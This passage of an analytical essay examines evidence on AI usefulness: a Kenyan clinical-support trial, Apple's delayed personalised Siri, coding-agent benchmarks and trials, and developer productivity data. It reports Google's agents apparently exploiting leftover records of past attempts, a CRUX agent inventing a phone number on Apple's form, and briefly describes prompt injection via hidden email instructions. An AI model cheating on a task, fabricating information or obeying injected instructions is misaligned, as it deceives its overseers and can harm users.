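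### A trial that followed the patients

In April 2025, four days after the first Penda study ended, another team began a randomized trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients three and 14 days later. The main outcome was treatment failure, such as returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care.

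Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The clinics contributed very uneven numbers of patients to the two groups. After the researchers adjusted for that and for differences between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have helped a little or not at all.

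The trial was too small to be conclusive. The researchers designed it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would have been a very large effect for a tool that only comments on someone else's work. They estimate that detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult during the earlier study and kept some of the habits, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

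Reviewers again preferred the notes of officers who had the tool, and more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The claim in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* rests on these judgments. But officers with and without the tool prescribed antibiotics correctly about equally often, and started treatment for high blood pressure equally often. The model cost four cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about fifteen cents, but these figures leave out the cost of building the tool and training people to use it.

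### What the checkers could check

AI medical advice seems to be safer when a trained person checks it. The Oxford volunteers checked the chatbots' answers themselves and did worse than people with a search engine. At Penda, clinicians checked the advice, and neither study found a patient it had harmed. In the randomized trial, experts rated about 4% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings unsafe or somewhat unsafe, and a patient reading those alone would have had little protection. No study has compared different checkers while keeping everything else the same, so nobody can say exactly how much of the variation in results is due to the checker.

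A trained person does not necessarily make the advice more useful, though. The Kano workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. In the Penda trial, the experts judged 92% of the warnings mostly or entirely appropriate, but judged only 28% of the officers' responses to them justified. Most of the mistakes must therefore have come from officers who did not fully follow good advice.

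People who can easily tell good advice from bad, like the specialists who tested Watson, often need advice least. Advice is more useful to less experienced clinicians when they can check it on the spot. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

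Njeri could quickly check whether the software was right, but a health worker who reads a suggestion to treat a patient's blood pressure more aggressively cannot, because the benefit may be preventing a stroke years later.

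## Apple's personalised Siri: shown in 2024, then delayed

A phone's digital assistant saves hardly any time if its work needs checking, because the owner usually has to open the app that the assistant was meant to save them from opening. Apple ran into this problem with a new version of Siri, the voice assistant built into iPhones since 2011. Apple showed the new version in June 2024, advertised it that autumn and released it in September 2026.

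### What Apple showed and advertised

Most people used the old Siri for timers, music and short messages. At its developer conference on 10 June 2024, Apple (2024) promised a Siri that would draw on the owner's messages, emails and photos. If the owner asked for "that podcast that Jamie recommended", Siri would find the episode whether Jamie had mentioned it in a text or an email. If the owner asked when Mom's flight was landing, Siri would find the flight details and look up the live arrival time. It would also take hundreds of new actions inside apps, such as sending a friend the photos from Saturday's barbecue.

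Apple wrote most of this in the future tense, but one picture caption stated that Siri "can now" take those hundreds of actions. Apple said the new features would start to arrive in beta that autumn and "some features" would follow over the next year, but it did not list which ones.

The iPhone 16 went on sale that September. One advertisement showed Siri doing something that no iPhone on sale could do. The actor Bella Ramsey sees a man whose name she has forgotten, asks Siri whom she met at a certain café a couple of months ago, and greets him by name.

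### What one request involves

The barbecue request sounds simple, but the software can fail at any of four steps.

| Step | What the software has to do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | Work out which Saturday the owner means | It picks the wrong weekend |
| Find the personal data | Choose the barbecue photos and the right Malia | It includes photos from later that night, or picks a colleague with the same name |
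| Choose an app action | Decide whether to text the photos, email them or share an album | It sends them to a group chat that includes Malia |
| Carry it out | Attach the photos and send them | The upload fails after the owner has put the phone away |

Software that got each step right 90% to 95% of the time would complete only about 66% to 81% of such requests, because every step has to succeed.

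A mistake by Siri also does more harm than one in a chat window. Someone who gets a poor answer from a chatbot can read it and ask again, and nobody else is affected. If Siri sends photos to the wrong person, the owner may be driving or walking and not see the mistake. Apple lets people withdraw a message for two minutes after sending it, but that only helps an owner who notices in time. If Siri gives a wrong arrival time, the owner may not find out until they get to the airport.

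The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had a hunch that the delay was about security, because the new Siri would have access to private data, be able to take actions and be exposed to messages from strangers. A stranger could hide instructions in an email and the model might follow them, an attack known as prompt injection. Apple gave quality as the reason for the delay.

### The delay and the reported success rate

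Apple announced the delay on Friday 7 March 2025 in a statement that TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri* printed in full. "It's going to take us longer than we thought," a spokeswoman said, adding that Apple expected to release the features "in the coming year". Apple gave the statement to a few journalists, and Pixel Envy's *Apple Confirms Delayed Launch of Personalized Siri Features* argued that features so prominent in Apple's advertising called for more than that.

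In Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025), John Gruber pointed out that Apple's original schedule already ran until the summer of 2025. He reasoned that Apple would not have needed a statement for a release in May or June, so he took the statement to mean that the features would come in the next year's software.

A week later Bloomberg reported on a leaked staff meeting at which Robby Walker, a senior director in charge of Siri, called the delay ugly and embarrassing. According to the passage Willison (2025) quoted, Walker said the features worked properly only "up to two-thirds to 80% of the time". The New York Times reported in April that Siri had got nearly a third of requests wrong in testing, which fits the lower figure.

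Both numbers come from journalists' sources, and Apple hasn't confirmed either. Nobody outside Apple knows which requests the testers used or what they counted as working properly.

Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, publicly explained the delay in several interviews in June 2025. He said Apple had a first design working before the 2024 conference and had felt confident of releasing it by December, or by spring at the latest. Months of further work did not make it good enough, so in the spring Apple moved to a second design it had already planned. Bloomberg reported that at a staff meeting that August, he described the first design as a hybrid, with one system for existing tasks such as setting timers and another, built on a language model, for new ones.

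Federighi also insisted that the 2024 film showed real working software. The Information had reported that the film surprised members of the Siri team because they had never seen working versions of some of its features. Even if Federighi is right, the film doesn't show that the software was reliable, because software that works two-thirds of the time would produce a good take within three attempts 96% of the time.

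### Ten requests a day

At the reported rates, someone who made ten requests a day would see two or three failures on an average day.

| Success rate | Failures in a 30-day month | Days with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds (reported) | 100 | 1.7% |
| 80% (reported) | 60 | 11% |
| 95% | 15 | 60% |
| 99% | 3 | 90% |
| 99.9% | About one every three months | 99% |

The last column assumes that failures fall at random.

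A success rate of two-thirds could still be useful if every failure were obvious. Suppose finding a flight time by hand takes 30 seconds and asking Siri takes ten. An owner who looks it up only when Siri fails spends 20 seconds on average, a third less than by hand. But an owner who cannot tell which answers are wrong has to look up every one, and spends 40 seconds.

The difference between requests is therefore larger than the table shows. Users can see when a request to find a photo has failed, so most would put up with a few misses, but hardly anyone would accept one message in five going to the wrong person.

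### The complaints and the settlement

Apple stopped running the advertisements after it announced the delay. In April 2025 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, found that Apple's website had wrongly suggested that the new Siri was available when the iPhone 16 went on sale. It recommended that Apple change or drop the claim "available now". Apple disagreed with the findings but agreed to follow the recommendations.

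Buyers filed a class action, *Landsheft v. Apple*, in March 2025. Shareholders brought a separate case that June, alleging Apple had misled them about how soon the features would be ready. Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle the buyers' case. The settlement is not a court finding that Apple broke the law.

The settlement covers Americans who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, according to Levine (2026), in *Apple Intelligence Settlement*. They have until 21 December 2026 to claim $25 per phone, which could rise to $95 depending on how many people claim. If the lawyers take a quarter of the fund, as one blogger expected, the rest would be enough to pay $25 each on 7.5 million phones, or $95 each on about two million. Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, thought $25 was poor consolation for anyone who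 had bought an $800 phone for these features. He saw no good remedy, since few buyers still had an old phone to go back to.

### Was Apple right to hold it back?

Walker told his staff that competitors might have released the features in that state, but that Apple wanted to keep its standards high. Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, said publicly that a product with an unacceptable error rate would have disappointed customers more than a late one.

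Apple's summaries of news alerts also support his view. In December 2024, the feature produced a false BBC headline saying that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple turned off the summaries for news apps the following month. That feature only displayed text, whereas the new Siri would have sent messages and changed records.

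Critics reply that Apple had already sold the feature. Thurrott's *What If Siri … Just Worked?* calls the 2024 announcement "vaporware and lies". Joswiak denied that the film was only a demonstration, and Federighi's account suggests Apple sincerely expected to finish on time.

Judging by the reported figures, Apple was right to delay the features in March 2025, but that does not excuse advertising them the previous September. Apple had either measured their success rate by then and advertised them anyway, or advertised them without measuring it. Bloomberg reported that Walker partly blamed the marketing department, which had wanted to promote the features before they were ready.

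### The second design

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models. According to news reports in February, the Gemini-based features were also delayed. On 8 June, Apple (2026) introduced "Siri AI", which it said it had rebuilt from the ground up.

Accounts differ on how Apple uses Gemini. Apple's announcement mentioned only its own models, which run partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Gemini to train those models, while Thurrott describes the assistant as running on Gemini.

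The new design has a component for each of the hard steps. An "orchestrator" coordinates the work. It can search Spotlight, the index of what is on the device, and use an "App Toolbox", presumably a list of the actions that apps offer. Siri AI can search another company's app only if the developer has connected that app to Spotlight.

Apple released Siri AI as an English-only beta on 14 September 2026, 27 months after the first showing. It runs on every phone covered by the settlement, so buyers who kept theirs now have roughly what Apple advertised. Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October. AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) reported that day that iPhone owners in the European Union still could not use it. Apple attributes that delay to the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. In June, Apple said that Siri AI would also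 be unavailable in China while it dealt with regulators there.

### How well it works

Reviewers have mostly been impressed. Jones (2026), in *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims*, used his own data to repeat three of Apple's 2026 demonstrations on a test version, and nearly everything worked. This is better evidence than Apple's demonstrations, because Apple did not choose the messages and photos. Singh (2026), in *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, expected Google's assistant to win easily but found that Siri AI worked better with the other apps on his phone.

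The technology columnist David Pogue tried 125 requests on the released version. In Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), Jason Snell noted some surprising successes and a few failures, many involving apps that Siri AI could not yet reach. By the statistical rule of three, even 125 successes in a row would imply only that the failure rate was probably below 2.4%. Someone making ten requests a day could still see a failure about every four days.

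In *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, Pogue (2026) then published his requests from one busy day. Siri AI found his hotel loyalty number while the desk clerk waited, and it used his photos to identify a barbecue restaurant he had visited on an earlier trip. It couldn't find his photo with Apple's Tim Cook. When he asked for the nearest food, it sent him through 98-degree heat to a vending machine inside a locked government building.

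Twelve of the fourteen requests in Pogue's log (86%) succeeded. With so few requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%, which includes both of Bloomberg's figures for the abandoned design. Pogue also picked the day to show what Siri AI could do, and only one of the requests sent anything to another person.

Some owners have found that Siri got worse at simple tasks. In *Siri is broken*, davep (2026) reports that he used to set timers and reminders almost instantly by speaking to his watch. After the update, these requests failed more often than not, and took about 20 seconds when they worked. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, admired the new version but had to wait several seconds for it to pause audio. Apple's first design would have left such tasks to the old system, so the slowness may result from abandoning that hybrid design.

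The inconsistency has lasted into the autumn. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, podfeet (2026) describes getting an instant, correct answer about an old donation but finding the assistant "hit or miss" on long walks. In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, published in November, Persaud (2026) judged it better than the old Siri but still clearly in a testing phase.

Outsiders would find it hard to measure the success rate, because every owner's messages are different and private. They could set up phones for invented people, with made-up messages and photos, and run the same requests many times. They would also have to check what Siri AI had sent, and to whom.

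Siri's past failures still affect how people use it. Snell had taught himself so well not to use Siri that he now struggles to remember to use it. In *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, Christoffel (2026) describes having likewise given up on it for nearly everything except reminders, timers, music and messages sent while driving. Anyone who had studied how people used Siri in 2025 could easily have concluded that they wanted little else from an assistant, but Pogue now says he has largely stopped opening apps.

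## Coding agents: from a staged build to software that ships

A programmer can check a coding agent's work far more easily than an iPhone owner can check Siri's. Coding agents edit the files of a software project, run the result and try again if something breaks. Researchers and companies have tested them in ways ranging from a staged build to counts of finished software. The more realistic tests have mostly given less favorable results, but agents have improved so quickly that much of this evidence comes from models that programmers no longer use.

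### Google's operating system

On 19 May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had written an operating system, the software that manages a computer's memory, files, screen and keyboard. The 93 agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, and each had a narrow job. One divided up the work, and others wrote code, reviewed it or looked for cheating. They called the model 15,314 times, which would have cost a customer $916.92. The finished system could run a free version of Doom, a shooting game from 1993.

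Google (2026) stressed that the agents had worked "from a single prompt", with no further human guidance or correction. It acknowledged that experienced developers would have written better code and that the system lacked much of what a modern one needs, such as a way to isolate programs from one another.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Princeton reliability study, replied within days in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* They pointed out that Google's own post described its prompts as "many thousands of lines" long. Google may have meant the standing instructions that organise the team of agents, which would be much the same for any project. It now sells the same arrangement to subscribers as a ready-made command, which supports that reading. But Google did not publish the instructions, so outsiders cannot tell how much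 it had adjusted them for this task.

The first time the agents produced a complete system, they finished suspiciously fast. Google found that they had been reading records of past attempts that staff had forgotten to clear, so it added safeguards and started again. Google deserves credit for reporting this, but it did not say how many attempts it made in all. The $916.92 covers only the run that worked, and a customer who needed several tries would pay more.

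The critics also asked whether the agents had copied existing code. Students often write a simple operating system as an exercise, and many examples are online. Google raised this problem itself and then gave the agents a harder task, reproducing AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games. But AlphaZero's design is public too. Comparing the agents' code with existing systems would have been a better check, which outsiders could not do because Google released neither the code nor the logs.

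Even so, Rabanser and colleagues counted the run as further evidence that teams of agents can work for long periods without getting stuck. One reader asked in a comment how a result nobody could check could be evidence of anything. The run would be weak evidence on its own, but outsiders can inspect some similar projects. For example, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had agents write a compiler, a program that turns code into computer instructions, for about $20,000. Users have publicly reported faults in it.

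### Rules for testing an agent on one long job

Some of the same researchers had already proposed rules for such tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an agent attempts one or a few long, realistic tasks. People may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and the testers mainly read the logs instead of computing a score.

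They argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do. If a task is precise enough for software to mark, a developer can also train a model on it, which pushes scores up. But an agent may also fail a task it could have done because a website's check for human users blocked it. Long tasks are also expensive, and nobody is going to pay to run the compiler experiment several hundred times to get an average.

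An open-world evaluation is usually one run of a task that the tester chose, so it cannot rank two agents and has most of the other weaknesses of a demonstration. It differs from a demonstration in how much the tester discloses, and Google met only some of the six standards that Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

| Recommended practice | What Google did |
|---|---|
| State what ability the test measures and what success would show | Presented the run as a sign that agent teams could soon take on projects lasting weeks, and admitted that the code was below professional standard |
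| Record every time a person steps in, and why | Said that nobody guided the final run, but not what would have counted as guidance |
| Analyse the logs and publish them | Told the story of the run without publishing the logs |
| Monitor the agent as it works | Had software restart stuck agents and an "auditor" agent look for cheating |
| Do practice runs first | Mentioned earlier runs, but not how many |
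| Report the cost | Gave the price and the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes (2.6 billion) |

### What CRUX has found

Kapoor and colleagues also started a project, CRUX, to run such tests regularly. For the first, they asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Programming benchmarks rarely cover the paperwork of releasing software, such as security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

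People stepped in five times. The researchers blamed four interventions on Apple's rules or a crash in the supporting software, and one on the agent, which had lost track of login details they had given it. They acknowledged that counting the crash as bad luck was a judgement call.

According to the logs, when Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up, using a number reserved for fiction, although it had asked for help with the login. The researchers had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. The app's sound switch did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had visible formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so its approval was a lower standard than it sounds.

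The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on writing and submitting the app. The rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, the agent reorganised the checks without being asked, cutting their cost from $35 an hour to $3. The researchers worried that app stores would soon receive large numbers of such submissions, and warned Apple four weeks before they published.

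In August, the same team tested agents on open-ended research, giving them six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both attempts.

According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents had some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. Other AI models reviewed the agents' drafts and caught many of the faults that the experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of their budget for using the models unspent.

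The experts knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The team is also publicly sceptical of forecasts that AI will soon automate research, so it recruited co-authors who disagreed and reported where they differed. Two papers are too few to support firm conclusions, but in both this test and CRUX's app test, agents did well when they could see immediately whether a step had worked. The research agents did badly at deciding which ideas were worth more time.

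### How SWE-bench Verified marks a patch

Most programming benchmarks avoid such questions of judgement by using software to mark answers. For about a year and a half, the benchmark companies quoted most was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each is based on a real bug report or request that a programmer had already dealt with.

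The tester restores the project's code to its state before the programmer's change and gives it to the agent with the report. The agent writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. The first group failed before the programmer's change and should now pass. The second group passed before and should still pass, which checks that the patch has not broken something else. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

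This is quick and repeatable, but a test written for one programmer's solution may reject another that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

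In one task, the report asked that a diagram tool show more information. The original programmer had written a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests looked for that name, which the report never mentioned. A patch that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed. In another task, the programmer had fixed three bugs together, but the task described only one of them. Agents fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

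OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers, because AI developers train on the projects' public code. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short hint from one bug report, the model reproduced the programmer's fix. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a comment from another project's code word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a fix from little more than the problem's identification number. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs the benchmark with internet access blocked and each project's later history deleted, as its *SWE-bench Verified* explains. This keeps agents from looking up the answer but does not remove what a model learned in training.

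OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other companies to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Of the problems audited, 59.4% were faulty. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%.

Scores kept rising anyway. In September 2026, *SWE-bench Verified* from Vals AI, a company that compares models, listed Claude Opus 5 first with 97%. On 500 problems, that would be 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have guessed some of the missing names from each project's conventions, which is a useful skill, but it had probably also seen many of the answers in training. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

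OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of leaked answers. However, OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed, so it could find tests that were too strict but not tests that were too lenient.

### Would a maintainer accept it?

Open-source projects have maintainers, experienced programmers who decide which changes to accept. A programmer who wants to change the code submits a patch as a "pull request". A maintainer reads it and either merges it into the project or asks for changes.

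In March 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The agents used five models, released between 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch.

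Maintainers disagree with one another and sometimes change their minds, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They may have had different standards from the original reviewers, and they were judging old problems without the automatic checks they normally run. They rarely considered the human patches far from acceptable, and on average rated them about 90% of the way there.

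METR treated 68% as the highest score anyone could expect and divided the models' results by it, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. These adjusted scores were on average 24 points below the scores from automatic tests.

METR's published figures imply that a little under 60% of the agents' attempts passed the automatic tests and that maintainers would have merged a little over 20%, a gap of 35 points. Adjusting for the human baseline raises the second number to about a third. That baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap at roughly 15 to 30 points. METR did not include this range in its estimate.

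The maintainers rejected some patches for untidy code or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch broke something else, or because it did not fix the problem despite passing every test. The newer Claude models' mistakes were more often in style, which is much easier to correct.

METR warned against reading this as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and could not respond to the review. After a rejection, a human programmer usually reads the comments, changes a few lines and resubmits the patch, and an agent could do the same, often very quickly. A team deciding whether to use an agent would want to know how many patches a maintainer would accept after one round of comments and how long those comments took to write, but METR did not measure either.

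Some conditions favoured the agents. METR deleted stray debugging files from their patches and told the maintainers not to mind if a patch didn't include its own tests, which many projects require. METR also found signs that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the pattern mostly disappeared when it considered only the best model at each date. The study shows that test scores in 2025 overstated how much of the agents' work was ready to use. It can't show how far this holds for later models.

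### FrontierCode, June to November

The next step was to build the maintainers' standards into a benchmark. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released one called FrontierCode in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They decided in advance which faults would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero, and other patches earn points for qualities such as readable code.

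FrontierCode uses software to grade what can be checked automatically and a language model to judge the rest. For instance, an agent has to write tests with its patch, and software runs them on the old, broken code. Tests that pass there do not detect the fault.

The standards can be strict. In one task, an agent had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another, so the maintainer counted the patch as a failure. A colleague could fix it in a minute or two. FrontierCode is therefore a good measure of how often an agent's work is ready to merge without edits, but a poor measure of how much time the agent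 saves a programmer who is willing to edit its work.

| Date and version | Tasks | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, first version | Hardest 50 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| June 2026, first version | Hardest 100 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| June 2026, first version | All 150 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| October 2026, version 1.1 | Revised set | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| October 2026, version 2.0 | New, larger tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
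| November 2026, version 2.0 | New, larger tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

The best scores from June (13.4%) and November (49.1%) are not comparable, because the first is for the 50 hardest tasks in the old set and the second is for a new set with stricter marking. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the human solutions to the new tasks change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average.

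Comparisons within a version are sounder. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives Fable 5 a score of 29.3% in June and Opus 4.8 the same 13.4%, so the new model more than doubled the best result on what were evidently the same 50 tasks. In October Cognition ran six models on the two newer versions, 1.1 and 2.0, and all of them did worse on 2.0. Their scores were within 8 points of one another on 1.1 but spread over almost 22 points on 2.0, which has longer tasks.

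Agents have therefore improved a great deal since June, but the scores cannot show exactly how much. To measure the improvement, Cognition would need to run Opus 4.8 on the new tasks or Fable 5.2 on the old ones. Outsiders cannot run these tests because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop them leaking into training data, so Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* carries the label "Not enough info". Cognition also sells a coding agent, which gives it a commercial interest in what the benchmark rewards.

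### Timing programmers with and without AI

Even if an agent's finished patches scored perfectly, an employer would not know whether the agent makes programmers faster, because programmers also have to explain the task, wait, read the result and repair it. METR measured all of this in a randomized trial in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI.

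In a trial of skilled developers working on large projects they already understood, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an uncertainty range from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. An AI model has least to add in this setting, and the trial used tools from early 2025.

METR began a second trial that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results the following February (METR, 2026). Tasks now took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The uncertainty ranges run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

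METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would bar them from using it on half of their tasks. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

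Leaving out the tasks that suit AI best would tend to make the trial understate AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts six of them to nine hours and the other four to four hours. AI then reduces the total from 100 hours to 70, a saving of 30%. If the developer keeps those last four out of the study, METR sees only the other six, where the work falls from 60 hours to 54, and reports a saving of 10%. The same thing happens if the people who gain most from AI stay away.

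This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with. In 2025 they badly misjudged how much it helped on average, but they could still have known that it is better at writing a routine script than at finding an obscure bug. METR is therefore probably right that the bias is towards understatement.

It is harder to tell which way other problems skewed the results. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and could not say how long each task had taken. Some chose different kinds of task because they had agents, or did the same task to a different standard. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off for reasons unrelated to AI. METR is now considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

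Programmers turned down paid work on their own projects because they did not want to give up the tools, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody needs them. Their refusals do not prove that the tools save time. People may prefer working with an agent because it is less tiring, and the developers in the first trial liked tools that were slowing them down.

### More code, but how much more software?

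*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to use AI to double their output. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

The order makes the doubling harder to interpret, because developers who know their employer is counting pull requests can split one large change into two. The steady share of reversals is reassuring, since hurried or careless work would probably have raised it. But a company reverses a change only when something has gone badly wrong, and untidy code of the kind METR's maintainers rejected might cause no trouble for years. The same share of twice as many pull requests also means twice as many reversals.

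Epoch AI tried to measure the size of the work, not just the number of pull requests. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked three AI models how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged work that would have taken one person more than 24 hours, by the models' estimates. The figure was 2% in the second quarter of 2025, based on only 101 days, and about 1% in the second half of that year. Most of the increase came after the start of 2026, around when Karpathy changed his mind about agents.

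Epoch calls its estimates an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would not have built all the same things. On a typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates of the hours was two and a half times the lowest. People who build a coding agent for a living are also likely to be unusually good at using one.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only about 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

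The simplest explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and prepare the release. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else as slow as before, and s is the share of the work that used to be coding, then the time each release takes, compared with before, is:

(1 − s) + s / 2.8

A 30% rise in releases means that each takes 1/1.3, or 77%, of the time it used to, which gives an s of about 0.36. The two figures are therefore consistent if coding was a little over a third of the work, which is a believable share. This calculation treats the largest reported rise in activity as a typical gain in speed, so it checks whether the explanation is plausible but doesn't estimate how programmers spend their time.

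Work is most likely to pile up at review. An agent can write a patch in minutes, but METR's maintainers would have sent back more than half of the agent patches that passed their tests. Every patch takes up a reviewer's time and counts as coding activity, even if no one ever uses the code. Better agents or better automatic review would shrink this part of the gap, though a company that lets AI approve AI's work has moved from augmentation to automation.

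Programmers also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's explanation is that AI draws people towards tasks that now take less time, such as building a polished data display when a simple table would have been enough. These tasks produce a lot of code but add very little to the released software.

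The survey answers are probably too high. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

Part of the gap may be a delay, since a change that a programmer writes in March may not reach users until the summer. If so, releases will catch up. Releases may also have grown larger without becoming more frequent, which a count would miss. But neither possibility explains why downloads lagged behind releases. It seems more likely that many of the extra releases were programs that few people wanted, or that users have limited time for new software.

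These explanations make different predictions, so better data could tell them apart. If review is the bottleneck, finished patches will wait longer and longer for a maintainer. If the cause is delay, releases will speed up even if coding activity stops growing. If programmers are spending their time on trivial work, the queues will be short and the extra releases will attract few users. Downloads are a poor guide to software that a company writes for its own staff, so the employer would have to look for the gain in its own costs and sales.

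## Whole paid jobs: freelance projects and office tasks

Programmers can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but someone who has paid for a floor plan or an advertisement has to look at it and decide whether it is good enough. To test agents on this kind of work, researchers have to pay people to make that decision hundreds of times. These tests are slow and expensive, but they reflect what a customer would think better than most benchmarks do.

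### The Remote Labor Index

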